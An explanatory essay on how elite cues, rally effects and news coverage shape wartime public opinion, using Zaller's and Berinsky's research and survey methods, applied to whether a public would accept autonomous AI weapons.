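# Elite cues, rally effects and how far wartime public opinion can be moved

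## What polls measure when a country is at war

Political scientists who study wartime public opinion look at what citizens think of their leaders, the wars their country fights and the means their government uses to fight them. Two of their findings are relevant to how freely a government can act. Many people take their view of a war from politicians they already trust, and publics sometimes unite behind the government after an attack. It is less clear whether either effect would lead people to accept a new kind of weapon, for example if a government at war announced that AI systems would make more attack decisions without a person approving them, and said that the war made this necessary.

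The United States is already preparing for such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon wants a new four-star headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. Earlier in 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Both events make a wartime announcement of the kind just described easier to imagine.

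### Leader, war and measure

In a hypothetical country six weeks into a war, a polling firm asks the same thousand adults three questions. It finds that 58 percent approve of the way the president is doing her job and 45 percent think it was right to go to war. Asked whether the army should let its drones attack without a person approving each target, 30 percent say yes, 55 percent say no, and the rest are unsure.

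Wartime polls can measure leader approval, war support and measure support, where the "measure" is a particular weapon, power or policy that the government uses in the war. The same person can support one and oppose another. A retired nurse might admire the president's calm on television and think the war a blunder, but still want drones that pick their own targets, because one might take her grandson's place at the front. A reserve officer might back the war but strongly dislike the president and consider such drones a disgrace. Suppose the enemy shells the capital and the president's approval jumps to 70 percent. Pollsters would have to ask about the drones separately to learn whether support for them had moved from 30 percent. It may have risen because frightened people want protection, or stayed the same because people can admire a leader's composure without sharing her views on weapons.

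### Cues, frames and rallies

Political scientists use "elite" to mean a person whose public statements reach many citizens, such as a president, party leader, legislator, general or prominent expert, regardless of wealth or family background. An elite cue is a public position taken by such a person that others use as a shortcut to form their own opinion. For example, a nurse who has never read the army's rules on drones may form her opinion of them knowing only that the president favours them and that a general she respects does not. *Assuming the costs of war* (Berinsky 2007) drew on surveys from the Second World War and the Iraq war and found little evidence that citizens make complex calculations of cost and benefit about military action. Instead, patterns of conflict among elites mattered. How many cues reach a person depends on her political awareness, which is how much political news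 she receives and understands. Researchers usually gauge it with factual questions about politics.

Framing an issue means presenting its substance so that some considerations weigh more than others. A president who calls autonomous drones the only way to stop the next bombardment emphasizes necessity, while an opponent who talks of machines deciding whom to kill emphasizes danger. A real announcement from the president combines a cue (her name) with a frame (her reason), so an ordinary poll taken the next morning cannot separate their effects.

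The president's supporters and her rivals' supporters will hear the announcement differently. The out-party is the party or parties not in government, together with their supporters. They matter a good deal to any sudden change in the polls because they have the most room to change their minds, while the president's supporters mostly approve of her already.

A rally is a short-term rise in approval of a leader or government after an attack, the start of a war or another international crisis. The political scientist John Mueller, who gave the idea its standard form, set stricter conditions on the event. The definition covers only leader approval. Support for the war and for particular measures may rise in the same week, but showing that requires separate evidence.

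### Three ways to measure a change of mind

The simplest tool is the repeated poll. A polling firm asks the same question, in the same words, of a fresh sample every week or month, and plots the answers. The plot shows how large a change was and how long it lasted, but it is a poor guide to what caused the change. If the president's approval rises between the beginning of March and the beginning of April, the cause could be the shelling of the capital on March 10, a fall in the price of fuel, or a good speech.

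In a survey experiment, the researcher tests causes directly by randomly giving respondents different information or wording. Half of them might read that the government wants to use autonomous drones, while the other half read the same text with an added sentence stating that the enemy already has them. Because chance alone decided who read the extra sentence, the researcher can attribute a difference in the answers to it, provided the difference is larger than chance would readily produce. But the setting is artificial. Respondents read a clear paragraph once, without distraction, and answer immediately. In an actual war, they would hear rival claims for weeks from people they like and dislike, and many would miss the government's message altogether.

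The unexpected-event design combines elements of both. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández explain it in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*. Interviewers for a large survey often need weeks to reach everyone. If something dramatic and unforeseen happens during that time, people interviewed before it serve as the control group and people interviewed afterwards as the exposed group. If 50 percent of the first group and 57 percent of the second say they are satisfied with the government, the estimated effect is seven percentage points. The paper uses the method to study satisfaction with the French government around the January 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, which happened during the European Social Survey's fieldwork in France.

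Comparing people who answered the same survey before and after an attack resembles an experiment, but with a real event. Using a single survey around a single date also leaves less room for other causes than comparing separate polls. But respondents were not randomly assigned to answer before or after the attack. Interviewers may finish one region before moving to the next, so that the "after" group lives somewhere else and votes differently.

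An attack also sets off other events. The government makes statements, the opposition decides whether to back it or blame it for the security failure, and journalists choose a tone. Muñoz and colleagues point out that the estimate then measures the joint effect of the attack and everything that followed from it. This is a problem for anyone studying rallies, because one of the things they most want to know is whether citizens responded to the attack itself or to opposition leaders who backed the government.

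*Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 42 million placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist, on survey data from 40 countries between 2002 and 2024. Standard ways of analysing these designs produced false positives at more than twice the conventional rate of 5 percent. A modest effect from one event is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than a pattern across many events.

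An announcement about autonomous weapons would suit this design poorly in any case, because the government picks the day. It might wait until its popularity is rising or a larger story fills the news, and Muñoz and colleagues warn against treating events as random when an actor has timed them with public opinion in mind. Researchers can use the design to learn something about how people respond to attacks, but they have to rely mostly on polls and survey experiments to study the response to the weapons themselves.

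### From decision support to autonomous weapons

What exactly would the government be announcing? Military AI ranges from software that informs a human decision to weapons that need no further decision once someone switches them on.

Decision support systems are at the modest end of the range. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes them as computerised tools that provide information for military decisions. Some filter and flag intelligence, some forecast enemy movements, and some recommend a course of action or nominate targets. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: commanders set objectives, staff identify and list targets, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the damage. Decision support can help in any of these, though using it to set overall objectives is still more of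 an aspiration. A system might propose a man as a target because his daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. A mistaken proposal harms him only if a person believes it and acts on it.

When a human is in the loop, a person must approve each attack that a system proposes. The same machine can operate with or without this procedure. Much drone warfare involves more human labour than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. In *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande put the crew behind one small Ukrainian or Russian attack drone at three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the explosive and a commander who decides on the strike.

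An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon's sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar signature, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile". The person who activated it has chosen a type of target and where to look, but does not know precisely what it will hit or when.

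A weapon can fit this description without AI. Land mines do, and so do the automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. The ICRC finds that, apart from mines, armed forces typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. Someone who tells a pollster that he opposes autonomous weapons is more likely to be picturing a drone hunting people through a town than a ship's gun shooting down a missile. Both are autonomous weapons, so unless the question specifies which kind, the results will mix opinions about the two.

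### One change, several descriptions

The categories blur in use. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, a human operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it independently, so the same hardware changes category with a change of setting. The human role can also shrink without a change of setting. People tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias, and an operator who approves every recommendation in a few seconds is only formally in the loop.

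International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. The US definitions are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. They depend on the role of the human operator, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The directive counts a system as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it, so long as it "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

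Officials and experts have described the directive in opposite ways. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it within 90 days. A defence official then told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Yet CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the original 2012 version, notes that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. If "in the loop" means approving each attack, the official's claim is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 definition, which includes weapons that need no further input. Perhaps the official was making the different but respectable claim that a person launches the weapon and answers for the result,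 since the same statement places responsibility on the operator and the chain of command.

Experts also disagree about how much the term "autonomous weapons" should cover. The ICRC leaves decision support out of its analysis. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon's definition to include software that directs other weapons, if that software can select and engage targets without an operator. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody has settled what the term means as the Pentagon pushes to put AI into weapons.

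Suppose a government changes the rules for a drone system so that the operator, who previously had to approve every strike, can now only veto one. A minister could call this faster decision-making under human supervision, while the opposition could say that the government has authorised autonomous weapons. Both descriptions are defensible, but each is also a frame. A pollster who wants to measure support for the change has to choose a wording too, and no wording will seem neutral to both sides.

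### What would count as resistance

In the imaginary country 55 percent opposed the drones. Whether that amounts to resistance depends on more than the figure.

Majority opposition means that more than half of all adults, with the undecided counted in the total, reject the measure when they know what it is and why the government says it needs it. A majority that appears only when the pollster leaves out the government's reason does not qualify.

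The opposition also has to last for several months, until leaders have made their case and any rally has had time to fade. If the 55 percent drops to 35 after a month of speeches about necessity, the poll measured a first reaction. It helps to know why people object. People whose opposition is principled reject autonomous weapons whatever the results, while those whose opposition is outcome-based reject them because they expect errors or harm. Someone who fears that the drones will kill the wrong people could change his mind if they turn out to be accurate, and his opposition could harden if they don't. He has more reason to move in either direction than someone who thinks that no machine should take a life.

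Finally, the opposition must be strong enough to affect votes or bring people out to protest. Telling a pollster that one disapproves takes little effort. Polls can measure strength indirectly, by asking respondents how important the issue is to them or whether it would change their vote, but people predict their own behaviour badly, and election results and the size of demonstrations are better evidence. Public resistance is real when a majority opposes the measure, still opposes it months later, and includes enough people who will vote or march over it that the government has to take notice. A small, determined movement may also constrain a government, sometimes more effectively than a large, indifferent majority, but that is resistance by the movement rather than by the public at large.

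## How cues from political leaders shape opinion about a war

Few citizens can judge for themselves whether a war is going well or whether the army needs a new weapon to win it. Most of what they know comes from other people, and much of it originates with politicians. The best-known account of how this information shapes opinion is the receive-accept-sample model, which the American political scientist John Zaller set out in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In the model, people receive some political messages and miss others, accept some of those they receive, and draw on what they have accepted when asked for their opinion.

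### Receiving, accepting and sampling

A person receives a message if she comes across it and understands it. Reception rises with political awareness. Someone who follows politics closely will know by evening that the president wants to widen a war, which someone who avoids the news may not learn for weeks. Reception also depends on how much publicity the message gets. A declaration of war reaches almost everybody, so awareness makes less difference.

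Whether a person accepts a leader's message depends on her predispositions, meaning the party loyalties and values she already has. A teaching summary, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, describes a "resistance axiom", which holds that people resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions only to the extent that they have enough background information to see the conflict. Cues from political leaders usually supply that information. A voter who dislikes the president's party and knows that her own party's leaders have condemned the war has grounds to distrust the president's case for it. Her neighbour, who votes the same way but missed the condemnation, may well find that case convincing. Politically aware people are therefore more likely to hear a message that conflicts with their predispositions, but less likely to believe it.

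The sampling step happens when a person answers a survey question. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that people rarely have a settled attitude to report. They recall a few of the ideas they have taken in, disproportionately those that the questionnaire or recent events have brought to mind, and base their answer on them. A person can therefore give different answers in March and April without having reconsidered anything. For the same reason, a question that mentions the enemy's drones may get a different answer from one that doesn't.

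The first two steps combine in a simple formula:

P(opinion change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance | reception)

The last term is the probability that a person accepts the message given that she has received it. "Change" means adopting the view the message urges. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, the probability of change is near zero if either of them is.

### A worked example

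The numbers in this example are invented. A government wants to widen a war, and its strategists want to know how many opposition-party supporters who do not yet favour the idea will change their minds. The government's message reaches 20 percent of those with low political awareness, 50 percent of those with moderate awareness and 90 percent of the most aware.

Suppose all elites back the war, including the out-party's leaders. The out-party's voters have heard no objection from anyone they trust, so those who receive the government's message accept it with a probability of 0.8. If the out-party's leaders dissent, the least aware voters who receive the message don't know about the dissent and still accept it with a probability of 0.8. The probability falls to 0.6 in the middle group and 0.2 among the most aware.

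| Awareness of out-party supporters | Reception | Acceptance if all elites agree | Change if all elites agree | Acceptance if own leaders dissent | Change if own leaders dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Dissent by leaders makes no difference to the least aware members of the out-party, but among the most aware it cuts the share who adopt the president's position from 72 percent to 18. If the three awareness groups are equally large, dissent halves the share of the whole out-party who adopt it, from about 43 percent to 21, and the most aware account for more than four-fifths of the drop. When leaders dissent, the middle group moves most, because its members follow the news closely enough to hear the president's case but not closely enough to have learned their own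 side's reasons for rejecting it.

The arithmetic leaves out the dissenters' own message, which would also win people over, mainly among those aware enough to hear it. A version that included both messages would show dissent hurting the government more.

These results correspond to two patterns that researchers look for in surveys. In the mainstream pattern, as the lecture slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to the American Political Process* define it, elites agree and better-informed people are more supportive of the war. In the polarization pattern, elites split and better-informed people follow the leaders who share their politics. The example shows polarization if we add the president's own supporters and assume they accept his message at a rate of 0.8 whatever the out-party does. When the out-party's leaders dissent, the gap between the two camps in the share persuaded is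 zero among the least aware, 10 points in the middle and 54 points among the most aware. On a graph of support against awareness, the two parties' lines move apart as awareness increases, whereas under consensus they rise together.

### How well the model fits

Zaller's best evidence comes from Vietnam. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), an essay reconsidering his book, he describes how moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war between 1964 and 1966, while highly informed liberals turned against it. Two messages of unequal strength would explain both shifts. The stronger pro-war message reached people with a moderate interest in politics, while the weaker antiwar message reached only the most attentive. It is harder to explain the split by supposing that the well informed simply thought harder about Vietnam, because slightly less informed people with the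 same values moved the other way at the same time.

The model did worse in Canada. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested it on the 1988 election, which the parties fought almost entirely over a free trade agreement with the United States. The survey covered 3,609 voters, with about 80 interviews on each of the campaign's 47 days. As the model predicts, more aware voters were more likely to receive the parties' messages. Among the most aware third, 65 percent knew where the parties stood, against 30 percent of the least aware third. But among people who had received the messages, predispositions shaped the opinions of the less aware just as much as those of the highly aware, contrary to the model's central prediction that awareness strengthens their effect. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a fierce enough debate, anyone who hears the parties at all can work out which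 side fits their values. They also object, reasonably, that the model's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is. Nobody has a firm rule for measuring either, so a defender of the model can usually interpret them in a way that fits the results.

Even so, the model is of some use for predicting opinion about new weapons. A rule on who approves drone strikes is less familiar than a declaration of war and attracts less attention, so opinion about it should depend more on people's political awareness. Leaders may not have influenced what a large part of the public thinks about it.

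Zaller cites work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that American partisans readily adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. A government may therefore lose few votes over a weapon that a large majority opposes in polls, if those people oppose it mainly because their party's leaders do.

### American opinion before and after Pearl Harbor

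Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, doubted many Americans' memory that everyone united behind the Second World War after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, so he went back to polls from the period. In *In Time of War* (2009), he used factual questions from each poll to build a scale of political information. In January 1941, interviewers asked people to name the country where the Greek and Italian armies were fighting, which was Albania. In June 1942, they showed people a map of the world and asked them to find places such as Iceland and Peru. Berinsky divided respondents into President Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and opponents, mainly by how they had voted. He then estimated how likely the least and best informed in each camp were to give a particular answer, allowing for differences such as region and social class.

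Some of Berinsky's estimates follow, in percent, running from the least informed to the best informed.

| Date of poll | Position | Roosevelt's supporters | Roosevelt's opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1940 | Send England more supplies if it would otherwise lose | 84 to 93 | 80 to 94 |
| January 1941 | Helping England win matters more than staying out of war | 31 to 73 | 35 to 44 |
| June 1941 | Oppose a peace that lets Germany keep its conquests | 52 to 76 | 56 to 47 |
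| June 1941 | Use the US Navy to guard ships carrying war materials to Britain | 44 to 67 | 26 to 24 |
| June 1942 | Take an active part in world affairs after the war | 59 to 97 | 67 to 89 |
| March 1943 | Join an international organization with its own police force | 25 to 80 | 23 to 72 |
| January 1944 | Refuse peace talks even if the German army overthrows Hitler | 57 to 86 | 46 to 72 |

Polls from the first half of 1941 show polarization. Among Roosevelt's supporters, the better informed were far more willing to help Britain than the poorly informed. Among his opponents, the better informed were about as willing as the poorly informed, or slightly less so. This difference between the two camps could be due to chance in January, but that is unlikely for the peace question in June. By June 1942, Republican leaders had joined Roosevelt in supporting the war, and the best-informed people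 in both camps had become its firmest backers.

However, Americans may have been responding to the attack on Pearl Harbor, and would have done so whatever their politicians said. Comparing 1941 with 1942 cannot show whether this is true, because the attack and the consensus among politicians came at about the same time.

The poll from October 1940 is more useful here because the country was still at peace. Roosevelt's challenger in that autumn's election, Wendell Willkie, also favoured aid to Britain, and support rose with information in both camps. The supplies question asked respondents to assume that England would certainly lose without help, which made agreement easy. But support also rose with information when the poll asked whether to send England more airplanes even if this delayed America's own defence programme, from 56 to 71 percent among Roosevelt's supporters and from 49 to 75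 percent among his opponents. So the mainstream pattern could appear without an attack. Berinsky argues more generally that Pearl Harbor did not significantly change opinion about intervention, and that support had already been rising in response to what leaders said about the fighting abroad.

Americans remained divided by party on some domestic questions during the war. In February 1944 a poll asked whether the next administration should concentrate on taking care of people, on working with businessmen, or on both. Among the best informed, 18 percent of Roosevelt's supporters and 52 percent of his opponents chose businessmen. Among the least informed, the figures were 12 and 24 percent. The estimates are too rough to show that information widened the gap, but the two groups clearly differed on a subject where the parties still disagreed. Wartime unity seems to have been limited to issues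 on which leaders agreed, which gives a government little reason to expect that support for a war will carry over to a disputed weapon.

### Casualties and the weighing of costs

Support for a war does not always fall as casualties mount. Mueller, who defined the rally, made casualties central to his explanation of falling support in Korea and Vietnam, but Berinsky's analysis of a Gallup poll, published by the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2006), gives a counterexample. Gallup interviewed people from December 31, 1944 to January 4, 1945, in the middle of the Battle of the Bulge, in which the United States suffered an estimated 70,000 to 80,000 casualties. It asked whether America should negotiate if Hitler offered to give up the land he had conquered. Seventy-three percent wanted to go on fighting until the German army was completely defeated, including 78 percent of Roosevelt's voters and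 73 percent of those who had voted for the Republican, Thomas Dewey. At the beginning of 2006, by contrast, almost 80 percent of Republicans but barely 20 percent of Democrats supported the war in Iraq, where far fewer Americans had died.

One poll from the 1940s, when survey methods were still crude, is weak evidence. Confidence in victory could also explain its result. In the same poll, 86 percent of Americans saw no chance of losing the war in Europe, and people may put up with heavy losses when they expect to win.

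To weigh the costs of a war, citizens would also need a rough idea of what they are, and the evidence that they have one is mixed. *The first casualty of war* (2009) reports that in an Associated Press poll of 1,002 American adults in February 2007, the median guess at the number of US troops killed in Iraq was 2,974, close to the true figure of about 3,100. The median guess for Iraqi civilian deaths was 9,890, far below estimates at the time, which started at more than 54,000, as Nyhan (2007) noted. A year later, when American deaths were approaching 4,000, *Awareness of Iraq War Fatalities Plummets* (Heimlich 2008) reported that only 28 percent could pick the approximate number, about half the share in earlier surveys.

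Even if people don't know how many soldiers have died, deaths could still matter to public opinion, since people might turn against the war if they knew the number. Berinsky tested this in the 2007 article that introduced his argument. In a survey experiment on Iraq, he told some respondents the correct number of American military deaths and compared their support for the war with that of respondents who weren't told. Learning the number made no detectable difference to support.

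The experiment shows that correcting people's mistaken estimates of the death toll does not change their opinion of the war, but not that deaths have no effect. Many respondents already knew that soldiers were dying in Iraq every week, so an exact total may have told them little new. Reading a number in a questionnaire is also very different from seeing funerals on the local news for months.

Berinsky also analysed an experiment with 3,963 respondents about military action in Korea, which varied the expected casualties and the positions of the two parties. His coefficients, added together, imply that a switch by both parties from opposition to support moved the opinions of Democrats and Republicans roughly five times as far as a switch from high to low casualties. But none of the individual coefficients for casualties or party positions is reliably different from zero, so the ratio is only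 suggestive.

Berinsky holds that citizens seldom weigh a war's costs and benefits for themselves. Battlefield events still matter because they affect the calculations of the elites who give ordinary people their cues, according to a summary of the 2007 article on Good Authority, a website where political scientists discuss research. For example, a bad month at the front may alarm a few senators, who say so in public, and their voters then begin to doubt the war. In this account, the same bad month would do little to opinion if the senators kept quiet. Other researchers, however, have found that events and conversations among friends also move opinion directly.

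### Opposing a war because of who supports it

The Iraq War is a difficult case for the theory because Democrats turned heavily against the war even though, for some time, their leaders gave them no clear antiwar message. Some Democratic legislators had voted to authorize the invasion, and the party's presidential candidates hedged.

Berinsky argues that people can also take cues from leaders they dislike. A Democrat who distrusted President George W. Bush could learn that Bush wanted the war and infer that she should oppose it. This takes even less information than following a friendly leader, because the president's position is usually the best-known fact about a war. In *Political Elites and Public Support for War*, Howell and Kriner (2007) linked 5,118 congressional speeches on Iraq to trends in public support and ran three survey experiments. Appeals worked best when they came from a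 politician of the listener's own party, or from one whose position clearly went against the politician's own interests. Consistent with Berinsky's argument, appeals from the other party occasionally pushed listeners the opposite way.

Dislike of a president is not enough to produce this reaction. Respondents to the 2004 American National Election Study, a large academic survey, were asked whether the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had each been worth the cost. Bush had led the country into both. Berinsky estimates that the gap between Democrats and Republicans over Iraq was much wider among people who knew more about politics. The party gap over Afghanistan hardly changed with political information, and better-informed people in both parties were more likely to call that war worthwhile. Almost all Democratic leaders had backed the Afghan war, which apparently gave attentive Democrats a reason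 to accept a policy that Bush's name alone would have led them to reject.

Some scholars question whether Democratic leaders were ever as quiet as Berinsky's account requires. Another Good Authority post argues that many Democratic politicians were openly critical by the summer of 2004, so ordinary Democrats may have been following their own leaders. The post also discusses the political scientist Gary Jacobson, who gives facts a larger role. In his account, Democrats turned against the war as they came to disbelieve the claims behind it, such as the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Survey data cannot easily separate these explanations, because Democratic politicians kept drawing attention to the missing weapons. Jacobson also found that Republicans who did not believe Iraq had such weapons supported the war more than Democrats who did, which suggests how much party mattered.

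### What the news carries

Most people hear these cues only through the news. In 1990 the political scientist W. Lance Bennett gave the name "indexing" to American journalists' tendency to match the range of views in their coverage of government policy to the range that officials are voicing. Reporters spend much of their time around officials, treat them as authoritative and regard disagreements between them as news. When senior politicians disagree about a war, journalists report the disagreement and also include professors, retired generals and protesters who share the critics' view. When officials agree, outside critics appear less often and further down the page, even if they are just as numerous and well informed.

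Indexing makes the silence of out-party leaders important. In the worked example, acceptance among the most aware out-party supporters fell from 0.8 to 0.2 because they knew that their leaders objected. If those leaders say nothing, as often happens after an attack, journalists have little dissent to report, and even an attentive reader may never see the argument that would have made her suspicious. The government then gets much of the benefit of bipartisan support without having to persuade out-party leaders to give it.

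Silence from opposition leaders still builds less support for a war than their endorsement would. Before the Iraq war, Bush's own enthusiasm was enough to make many Democrats suspicious, and they could also hear criticism from abroad. The same Good Authority post describes research by the political scientists Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino, who found that American news organizations often reported foreign opposition in the months before the invasion, even though domestic elites publicly voiced very little. They argue that this coverage helps explain why so many Democrats and independents stayed opposed. Indexing is a tendency with exceptions, and a government planning a controversial weapon would have to contend with foreign governments and international organizations even if it won over the opposition at home.

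Drawing on earlier media research, Howell and Kriner note that politicians who contradict their own party get more news coverage. They contrast criticism of Bush's "war on terror" by Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, with the expected criticism from Senator Ted Kennedy, a Democrat. A single critic from the president's party can therefore do a government unusual damage, and an opposition legislator's support for its policy is unusually valuable.

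### Why leaders fall silent

One of the strongest influences on whether politicians speak out about a war is how they expect voters to react. In September 2002 Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans would favour invading Iraq if the United Nations supported it, but only 37 percent if the UN opposed it. Prominent Democratic senators such as Tom Daschle and John Kerry at first wanted to wait for the UN, and public opinion seemed to be on their side. Zaller recounts that within weeks they had moved to Bush's position, as had House Democrats in close races. Other Democrats told reporters anonymously that many members who opposed the president's strategy would vote for it because they feared a backlash.

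These Democrats were betting that the polls were a poor guide to what voters would do once Republicans accused them of weakness. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinion" for the opinion people will hold at some later point, often the next election, after a policy has had its effects and the other side has attacked it. Zaller finds the same fear behind American policy in Vietnam. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy privately told a journalist that the United States had no hope of staying there, but that he could not surrender the territory to the communists and still win re-election. Zaller infers that Kennedy did not think he could persuade Americans to accept the loss.

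This creates a problem for studies that measure how far the public follows its leaders, including Zaller's and much of Berinsky's work. Researchers can observe only the cues that politicians gave. If politicians mostly take positions they expect much of the public to accept, and keep quiet about the rest, the record will contain many successes and few failures, and leaders will look more persuasive than they are. Zaller accepts this criticism of his book, though he still thinks that cues moved opinion in the cases he studied. A president who announced a weapon that most voters disliked, because he believed the war left him no choice, would be giving the sort of cue that past leaders tended to avoid. Their record would therefore probably overstate his chances of persuading the public.

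## What limits the influence of leaders' cues

Survey experiments are a better guide than the historical record to how far leaders can persuade the public, because they can test cues that no cautious politician would give. Political scientists have run many of these experiments. *Bringing the Public Back In* counts 27 articles with a survey experiment on the US public in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* alone between 2020 and 2024. In some experiments, people follow their party's leaders on foreign policy, while in others they hardly react to them.

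### When the parties already disagree

Most experiments test a single issue, which Guisinger and Saunders (2017) suspected was one reason why results conflict. For *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, they ran nine similar experiments on subjects that ranged from climate change and China's growing power to military action and international organizations. All respondents read a basic description of the issue. Some also read information that many experts accept, attributed to Republican experts, Democratic experts or experts with no stated party. Because the information was the same under each attribution, the researchers could tell whether people were responding to the message or the messenger.

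The effect of experts' messages depended on what the public thought beforehand. On some issues, many people disagreed with the experts or had no opinion, and Republicans and Democrats were not far apart. On these issues, every version of the message moved opinion towards the experts' view, even when the experts belonged to the other party. On issues that already divided the parties, respondents resisted experts with no party label and were moved only by endorsements from their own side, which drove Republicans and Democrats further apart.

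Guisinger and Saunders also point out that a message can have a small effect because most people already agree with it. If 85 percent of people agree with the experts, even a perfect message can convert only the remaining 15 percent. A researcher who overlooked this might wrongly conclude that people ignore experts.

A rule on who approves drone strikes is probably closer to the first kind of issue, since few voters have connected it with either party. A president arguing for it could then persuade people well beyond his own supporters, but so could an engineer warning against it. This might not last, because once a president publicly backs a weapon, both parties have a reason to take sides. The messages Guisinger and Saunders tested also all urged views with at least some expert support in both parties, an advantage the president would lack.

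Researchers who stress elite influence can reasonably reply that the parties' supporters may be far apart on an issue because their leaders have argued about it for years. Guisinger and Saunders allow that past debate shapes the opinions people bring to an experiment. If leaders' earlier cues divided the supporters, that would partly explain why a new cue fails on such an issue.

### What other citizens think

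In July 2014 Israel responded to rockets from Gaza with airstrikes and then a ground incursion. Leading Republicans and Democrats in Washington defended Israel, and the Senate unanimously passed a resolution blaming Hamas. The public was more divided. In a Pew poll, 60 percent of Republicans blamed Hamas for the violence, while 29 percent of Democrats blamed Hamas and 26 percent blamed Israel. Gallup found that 65 percent of Republicans thought Israel's actions were justified. Among Democrats, 31 percent agreed and 47 percent disagreed.

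Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, start from this case. They ask why so many Democrats disagreed with their party's leaders if people know little about foreign affairs and copy those leaders. They answer that people who lack information still have principles and also take cues from one another.

The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues*, which Kertzer co-wrote, describes five survey experiments that compared the two kinds of cue. The experiments involved about 4,500 American adults and ran between 2014 and 2016. Each participant read an invented newspaper article, presented as real, about a policy under debate in Washington, such as sending special forces against terrorists in the Middle East. The researchers randomly varied whether the parties, or in some versions a veteran member of Congress, supported the policy. They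 also varied whether most people taking the survey, or most of those with similar politics to the reader's, supported or opposed it. Some readers got no elite cue, and some got no social cue.

Learning what other respondents thought consistently moved people's opinions, raising support for a policy when those respondents favoured it and lowering support when they opposed it. This held even for the obscure question of whether the United States should comply with the international body that arbitrates disputes between investors and governments. The effect of party cues varied widely by issue, and they had little effect on Trump voters or people with low trust in government. Kertzer and Zeitzoff conclude that cues from peers are at least as strong as cues from political elites. But people's general attitudes to military force and to America's role in the world mattered far more than either.

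These findings don't refute Zaller's model, in which people's predispositions strongly influence which messages they accept. The Gaza polls are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because a Senate resolution gets little publicity and many Democrats may never have heard of it. The experiments also tested cues from parties and members of Congress, not from a president, and a Trump voter who ignores "party elites in Washington" might still follow Trump closely.

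Outside an experiment, the influence of peers is hard to separate from that of leaders. According to the Weatherhead Center's article, people pick up much of what they tell their friends from politicians, who choose messages they know will appeal. Still, published polls may have some influence of their own. If voters read that most of the country opposes letting drones attack without approval, some will probably become more opposed, whatever the president says.

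### News from the war

The political scientists Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling think a president's influence depends on how long the war has lasted. They call his leeway the "elasticity of reality" and define it, in Nieman Reports' *Reporting From Faraway Places*, as the relative size of the gap between rhetoric and reality that journalists and the public will accept at a given time.

Early in a war, officials can describe it largely as they please, and their account can differ widely from events. The fighting is far away, and reporters rely on officials because they have few independent authorities to consult. Later, journalists find other sources and begin to check what the government had told them, as they did with the Bush administration's claims about Iraqi weapons. A president who exaggerated early on then has less freedom in how he describes the war, because people know more and have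 learned how far to trust him.

In *Reality Asserts Itself*, Baum and Groeling (2010) examined this argument using news coverage of the Iraq war from 2003 to 2007, their own survey of attitudes to the war, and data from more than 200 opinion polls. They expected the influence of leaders' rhetoric and, less obviously, of events to shrink over time.

A simple average shows why speeches and events might both lose influence as a war goes on. Suppose a woman's view of how the war is going is the average of the monthly reports she has heard, each scored from 0 (disaster) to 10 (triumph). The first report, a 10 from the president, determines her view entirely. If the next eight are all 2s, her average falls to just under 3. Another 10 in the tenth month raises it by only about 0.7 points, whether it comes from a speech or a real victory. Baum and Groeling add that a sustained change in events may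 eventually restore the influence of both, presumably because people stop trusting their earlier view of the war.

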